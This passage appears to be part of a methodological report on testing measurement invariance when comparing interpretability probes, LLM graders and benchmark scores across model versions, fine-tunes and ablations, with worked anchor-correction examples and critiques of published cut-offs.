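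A model that changes but keeps its name is also a poor way to compare the difficulty of two versions of a benchmark. If maintainers had tested Fable 5 on an old version of APEX-SWE in June and on a new version after the re-release, they would have concluded that the new version was about 10 points harder, even if the two were equally hard.

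## What should a comparison show before its result is believed?

A reader of two scores for a model, such as Fable 5's before and after its re-release, usually can't tell how much of the difference comes from the instrument. Only the researcher can make the extra measurements needed to find out. The levels of invariance come from psychology, and AI researchers have developed checks for erased properties, frozen probes and replaced graders. Applying the levels to probes and graders as tests, and the order of the steps below, are new to this report. Nobody has tested whether comparisons that pass these checks are right more often.

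### Criteria for probes and graders

The tests rely on anchors, which here means sentences or outputs whose true value should not have changed. Each level in the table also requires the levels above it.

| Level | Question | Test for a probe | Test for a grader | What the researcher may compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Does the score reflect the same property in both conditions? | In each condition, a probe can decode the property from examples that separate it from rival labels | In each condition, the grader separates outputs that people rate good from those they rate bad, including bad ones that sound convincing | Whether the property is present |
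| Metric | Does a one-unit rise in the property raise the score equally? | The frozen probe's scores on the anchors have the same slope | The grader's scores rise equally steeply with human scores | Gaps within each condition, such as the gap between two topics |
| Scalar | Does the same level of the property give the same expected score? | The anchor scores also have the same intercept | Outputs that people rate equally get the same average score | Average scores, and results at a fixed threshold |

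For a truth probe, the anchors can be simple true and false statements. The slope is the gap between the average score of the true statements and that of the false ones after the intervention, divided by the same gap before it.

Not every claim needs all three levels. A claim about AUROC still holds if all the scores are shifted or stretched uniformly, but a claim about a fixed threshold may not. *Have I Seen Enough?* applied a frozen probe to an outside benchmark. The probe ranked cases with an AUROC of 0.748 but classified only 14% of them correctly at its old threshold. A threshold chosen on the new data raised accuracy to 87%. That is still weak evidence for the probe, because only 13% of the cases were "ready", so always answering "not ready" would have done as well.

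Published invariance checks for AI mostly concern models that answer questionnaires written for people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) advises researchers to test invariance before substituting a model's scores for a person's, and *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gives a similar warning about total scores. The same logic should hold for probes, but this extends their advice.

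### A procedure

1. State the claim, along with a result that would refute it. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order*, part of an online framework for judging claims about how models work inside, recommends doing this before choosing instruments. "Fine-tuning weakened the representation of truth" is too vague. "A new linear probe will have an AUROC at least 0.05 lower on these sentences" could turn out to be false.
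2. Choose a frozen probe for a claim about an existing monitor and refitted probes for a claim about erasure. For most other claims, use both, as Jayabahu recommends. If the grader has changed, have the old and new graders score the same saved outputs.
3. Fix every other part of the instrument, including parts that are easy to overlook, such as a probe's standardisation and a grader's parser.
4. Score the anchors in every condition.
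5. Repeat the measurement with nothing changed to estimate the noise.
6. Report the raw scores, the anchor scores and the noise, with the settings and the dates of the runs. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) also asks for routine reporting of how much results depend on the grading model, its version and the prompt. It warns that better models don't by themselves remove the need to test invariance.

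Step 3 also applies to how the model is run. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes under one batch size and numerical precision and scored them under others. When the probes were applied to the prompt, only 0.076% of their verdicts changed. When they were applied to text the model was generating, 2.8% changed, mostly because rounding errors had led the model to write different words. Where the words differed, 12.9% of the verdicts changed. A base model and its fine-tuned version will differ in their wording far more often, so a researcher comparing their activations should run both models on the same saved text.

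### How large must a difference be?

If identical runs have a standard deviation of σ, two of them will differ by more than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.8σ, only 5% of the time. *DecoyCount* (2026), a benchmark on counting in images, measured this noise before comparing any models. Three runs of each of 18 combinations of model and prompt gave a pooled σ of 0.70 points, so the benchmark treats gaps below 1.93 points as no difference.

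A researcher who estimates σ from a few runs of one condition needs a higher limit, because the estimate is uncertain. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) ran each test five times and set the limit at 3.93 standard deviations. By the same formula, three runs would require 6.1. Pooling avoids the higher limit but assumes that the noise is similar everywhere. In *DecoyCount*, the standard deviations ranged from 0.19 to 2.47 points, so the pooled limit is probably too low for the noisiest combination. Noise can also reverse a result. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes an estimated effect that went from +23.3 to −9.3 percentage points when researchers repeated nominally the same experiment.

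Repeating the measurement is enough to show that one fine-tuned model differs from its base, but a researcher who claims that the fine-tuning recipe causes the difference has to repeat the fine-tuning too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran a recipe with new random seeds but the same data and benchmark. The variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points that researchers usually quote for a benchmark of that size.

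One objection is that most AI studies have too few models for any of this to work. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined seven AI systems with time horizons on both the old and new versions of METR's task suite. The slope relating the new horizons to the old ones, measured in doublings, was 1.21, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. With seven systems, a study can reliably detect a slope only if it differs from 1 by about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems with the same noise and spread. So if a study of seven models finds no significant difference from 1, it hasn't shown that the two scales match.

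The objection is weaker when comparing one base model with one fine-tuned version, because the slope then comes from anchor sentences, and a researcher can use hundreds of them. This makes the comparison precise for that pair, but it provides no evidence about other pairs. For benchmarks, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends comparing models question by question and averaging over repeated answers, which together reduced the noise several-fold in its examples.

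### An ablation

Suppose a researcher claims that an ablation removed truth from a model's activations and so made the model worse at checking facts. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes registering the prediction before generating the test data, then intervening at several strengths and with controls. The researcher might predict that no new linear probe will have an AUROC above 0.60 and that fact-checking accuracy will fall by at least 10 points.

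Only refitted probes can test the first half of this prediction. In one such check, Jayabahu fitted a new probe on 420 examples and scored it on 180 others. The check used the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, since a reversed ranking is also informative. Under this rule, a useless probe scored on 180 examples, half of them positive, averages about 0.53 rather than 0.50.

The anchors for an ablation are properties it should not change, such as the language and length of each sentence. If new probes for these also get worse, the ablation did general damage. Ablating random directions is another control. The researcher can also vary the strength by subtracting only half of the component along the direction. A partial loss at half strength would support the claim, but the claim could still be true without one, since a model may perform normally as the signal weakens, up to some point, and then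 fail abruptly.

### A fine-tune

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used frozen probes to measure what fine-tuned models believe. It fitted the probes to the base model's activations for 1,600 statements and checked that they generalised within that model before applying them to any other. It then measured how far the probes' scores drifted in each fine-tuned model, under a plain prompt and three system prompts. Anchors can help determine how much of this drift comes from the probe.

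Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on articles that debunk myths about nutrition, and wants to know whether the model now represents the myths as less true. The anchors are statements on other subjects, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". The researcher scales the frozen probe so that, in the base model, false anchors average 0 and true ones average 1. Each anchor's value *x* is its score *s* in the base model, so *s* = *x* before the fine-tune. Afterwards the anchors follow the line

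*s* = 0.3 + 0.8*x*.

To put a new score on the old scale, the researcher reverses the formula: *x* = (*s* − 0.3)/0.8.

| Average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False anchors | 0 | 0.30 |
| True anchors | 1 | 1.10 |
| Myths, raw score | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Myths, anchored value | 0.60 | 0.31 |

The anchored value fell by 0.29, about half of its original level. The raw score fell by only 0.05, which on its own would suggest that the articles had little effect. The probe fails the metric test because the slope is 0.8 and the scalar test because the intercept is 0.3, but the anchors make it possible to correct for both.

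The correction is only as accurate as the line. If individual sentences scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.5, and there are 100 myths and 100 anchors of each kind, the standard error of the 0.31 is about 0.08. The fitting method also matters, because noise in the anchors' first scores can flatten the line. If a fifth of the variance in those scores is noise, an ordinary regression of the new scores on the old ones gives a slope of about 0.8 even if nothing has changed. This is a particular risk with graders. Comparing the averages of anchors known to be true and false avoids the problem, because noise in individual scores largely cancels within each group.

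The researcher also needs a refitted probe, trained on statements that separate truth from other properties, such as how familiar a claim sounds. If truth can no longer be decoded at all, the frozen probe's line has no useful meaning. The researcher has to run this check on the model being studied. In *Represented but misread*, probes that read the text usually transferred well, but one model still lost 0.54 in *d*′ at one layer.

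### When the anchors move too

The most serious objection to anchors is that the intervention may change them. Li's anchors for graders avoid this problem because they are saved answers. A probe's anchors are more vulnerable because the fine-tuned model has to process the sentences itself. Training on confident articles might have made the model more likely to accept any statement, in which case it really does treat the false anchors as truer than before.

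| Real change in the anchors | Probe's formula after the fine-tune | Myths' value afterwards | Fall from 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *s* = 0.3 + 0.8*x* | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| All rose by 0.1 | *s* = 0.22 + 0.8*x* | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| All fell by 0.1 | *s* = 0.38 + 0.8*x* | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| False ones rose by 0.3 and true ones by 0.1 | *s* = *x* | 0.55 | 0.05 |

All four rows produce the same scores. A real rise of 0.1 in every anchor adds 0.1 to the myths' value, so an unnoticed change in the anchors makes the result wrong by the same amount. In the last row, the probe hasn't changed and the raw scores were right.

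To choose between the rows, the researcher needs evidence from outside the probe. They can ask both models whether the anchor statements are true, or give them tasks that depend on the answers. If the fine-tuned model rejects "Paris is in Japan" as firmly as before, the probe's scale has probably shifted. Anchors from several subjects also help, because a change limited to one subject would put that subject's anchors on a different line from the others. But these anchors can't reveal a general rise in credulity, because it would affect every subject. If the researcher can't rule that out, the evidence supports only a range, such as a fall of between 0.05 and 0.29.

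### A new model version

*The Moving Target* (2026) compares three generations of open models within each of several release lines. It fixes the exact weights, the 200 questions from each benchmark and three prompt templates, and compares the observed changes with 5,000 simulations in which nothing changed. It also scores each model in two ways, as a share of the answers its parser can read and as a share of all answers. Suppose the old version gets 150 of 200 questions right and gives 20 unreadable answers, while the new version gets 155 right and gives none. The score falls from 83% to 77.5% as a share of readable answers, but rises from 75% to 77.5% as a share of all answers.

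Researchers can hold less constant when a company hosts the model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a model's behaviour changed even though its identifier stayed the same. At a low setting, the model used extended reasoning in 59% of runs in June and in none later. Recording the date and rerunning a few anchor questions would expose such a change.

A small change in the total score can also result from large gains and losses that mostly cancel out. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, had two versions of Llama answer 2,000 questions ten times each. The newer version scored 1.6 points higher overall. Among the questions that weren't already nearly always right or nearly always wrong, 34% became reliably easier and 28% reliably harder. Asking each question only once missed 42% of the reliable changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged questions, so identifying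 which questions changed requires repeated runs.

There is good evidence that anchors correct the average when the grader's version changes. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade 977 practice essays for a Brazilian national exam on a scale from 0 to 1000. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 would have produced a false decline of 133 points. Calibration on 100 essays with human scores removed this decline on average, leaving an error of up to about 13 points in 95% of cases. Calibration improved the scores of individual essays much less. Across the twelve graders, the typical error fell only from 191 points to 160 with a constant correction, and to 154 with a linear one.

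Unchanged models can serve as anchors for human graders too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied votes in which people compared two models' answers and could call both bad. Of 18 unchanged models, 17 received significantly more "both are bad" votes over time, with an average rise of 1.40 percentage points a month. Subtracting the trend in votes on other unchanged models reduced the average rise to 0.19 points. Three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall, so a shared correction doesn't remove every difference.

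These checks take time, but many cost little. Sunkavalli found that regrading 20 essays detected four of five changes of grader, though the smallest change, of 19 points, needed about 100 essays. Stress tests suggest that Zhang and Yang's grader audit can work with about 24 anchors, half the number they used. Li's continuous monitoring costs about 64% as much as having the strong grader score every answer, because a cheaper grader does most of the scoring. Human scores and repeated fine-tuning cost more. A researcher who can't repeat the fine-tuning can still make a claim about the one model it produced.

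### Where do the cut-offs come from?

Mechanistic Validity already proposes invariance tests for measures of circuits, which are groups of model components that researchers think carry out a particular task. One of these tests, *F07 — Measurement Invariance*, ranks circuits by their scores in different contexts, such as two sets of prompts, and compares the rankings.

| Result | Reading in *F07* |
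|---|---|
| Rank correlation above 0.9 | Comparisons between contexts are valid |
| Rank correlation from 0.7 to 0.9 | Only comparisons of order are valid |
| Rank correlation below 0.7 | The measure means different things in different contexts |
| DIF on more than 20% of items | Substantial non-invariance |

The page lists four psychometric papers as its theoretical basis but gives no source for these numbers. A high rank correlation also can't establish scalar invariance. In the nutrition example, the line *s* = 0.3 + 0.8*x* preserves the order of the anchors, so their rank correlation is 1.0. According to the table, comparing the raw scores would be valid, even though they understate the fall by 0.24. The DIF test is meant to check absolute scores, but it can miss a shift that affects all items equally.

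The cut-offs are also unstable when there are few circuits. With only five, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1.0 to 0.9, which moves the result to the second row. Two unrelated rankings of five circuits have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

The closest published figures, from work on the psychometric method called alignment, don't support the cut-offs in *F07*. In *IRT studies of many groups*, Muthén and Asparouhov (2014) required a correlation of at least 0.98 between true and estimated group averages before they trusted a ranking. As a rough rule, they accept up to 25% non-invariant item parameters and recommend a simulation above that. But the 0.98 depends on true values known from simulations, and the 25% applies to averages that alignment has already adjusted. For raw averages, even a 20% limit can be too lax. If one questionnaire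 item in five has an intercept 1.2 points too high, the questionnaire passes with a raw average 0.24 points too high. Muthén and Asparouhov also warn that if most items shift by the same amount, alignment treats the shifted items as the stable ones.

The framework's other pages set different conditions. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M2 — Invariance* passes a measure if a test finds no significant difference between prompt templates (*p* > 0.05). This makes it easier to pass with a small sample, even when the templates differ. With two templates, ten prompts each and a real difference of half a standard deviation, the measure would pass about 82% of the time. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity* instead requires scores from different model sizes to differ by no more than the standard deviation across random seeds. Two single runs of the same model would fail that condition 48%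 of the time. When differences are large, the page recommends recalibrating the instrument for each model size, but this is a form of refitting and could remove a real difference between the models.

According to the same page, researchers should also run their measures on an untrained model. Sutter and colleagues' proof about overly flexible maps gives this recommendation better support.

Another objection to cut-offs for invariance is that real data almost never meet them. Tests rejected both metric and scalar invariance in Muthén and Asparouhov's data on civic knowledge, from 14 countries in two surveys. *Exploring the associations of generalized trust, climate change conspiracy beliefs and freecycling*, which covers 34 cultures, calls full invariance nearly unattainable with so many groups and uses the 25% rule instead. *External Developmental Assets and Positive Identity Among Emerging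 Adults* lets some intercepts differ between countries and cites research finding that ignoring a single unequal loading or intercept does little harm. The harm depends on how large the inequality is, as the anxiety questionnaire showed.

A researcher can calculate how much the non-invariance changes the answer instead of treating invariance as pass or fail. In the nutrition example, the correction of 0.24 is almost five times the raw fall, so the raw comparison is useless. If the anchors had followed *s* = 0.01 + 0.99*x*, the correction would have changed the myths' value after the fine-tune only from 0.55 to 0.545. With enough anchors, a strict test would still reject invariance, even though the correction would barely change the result.
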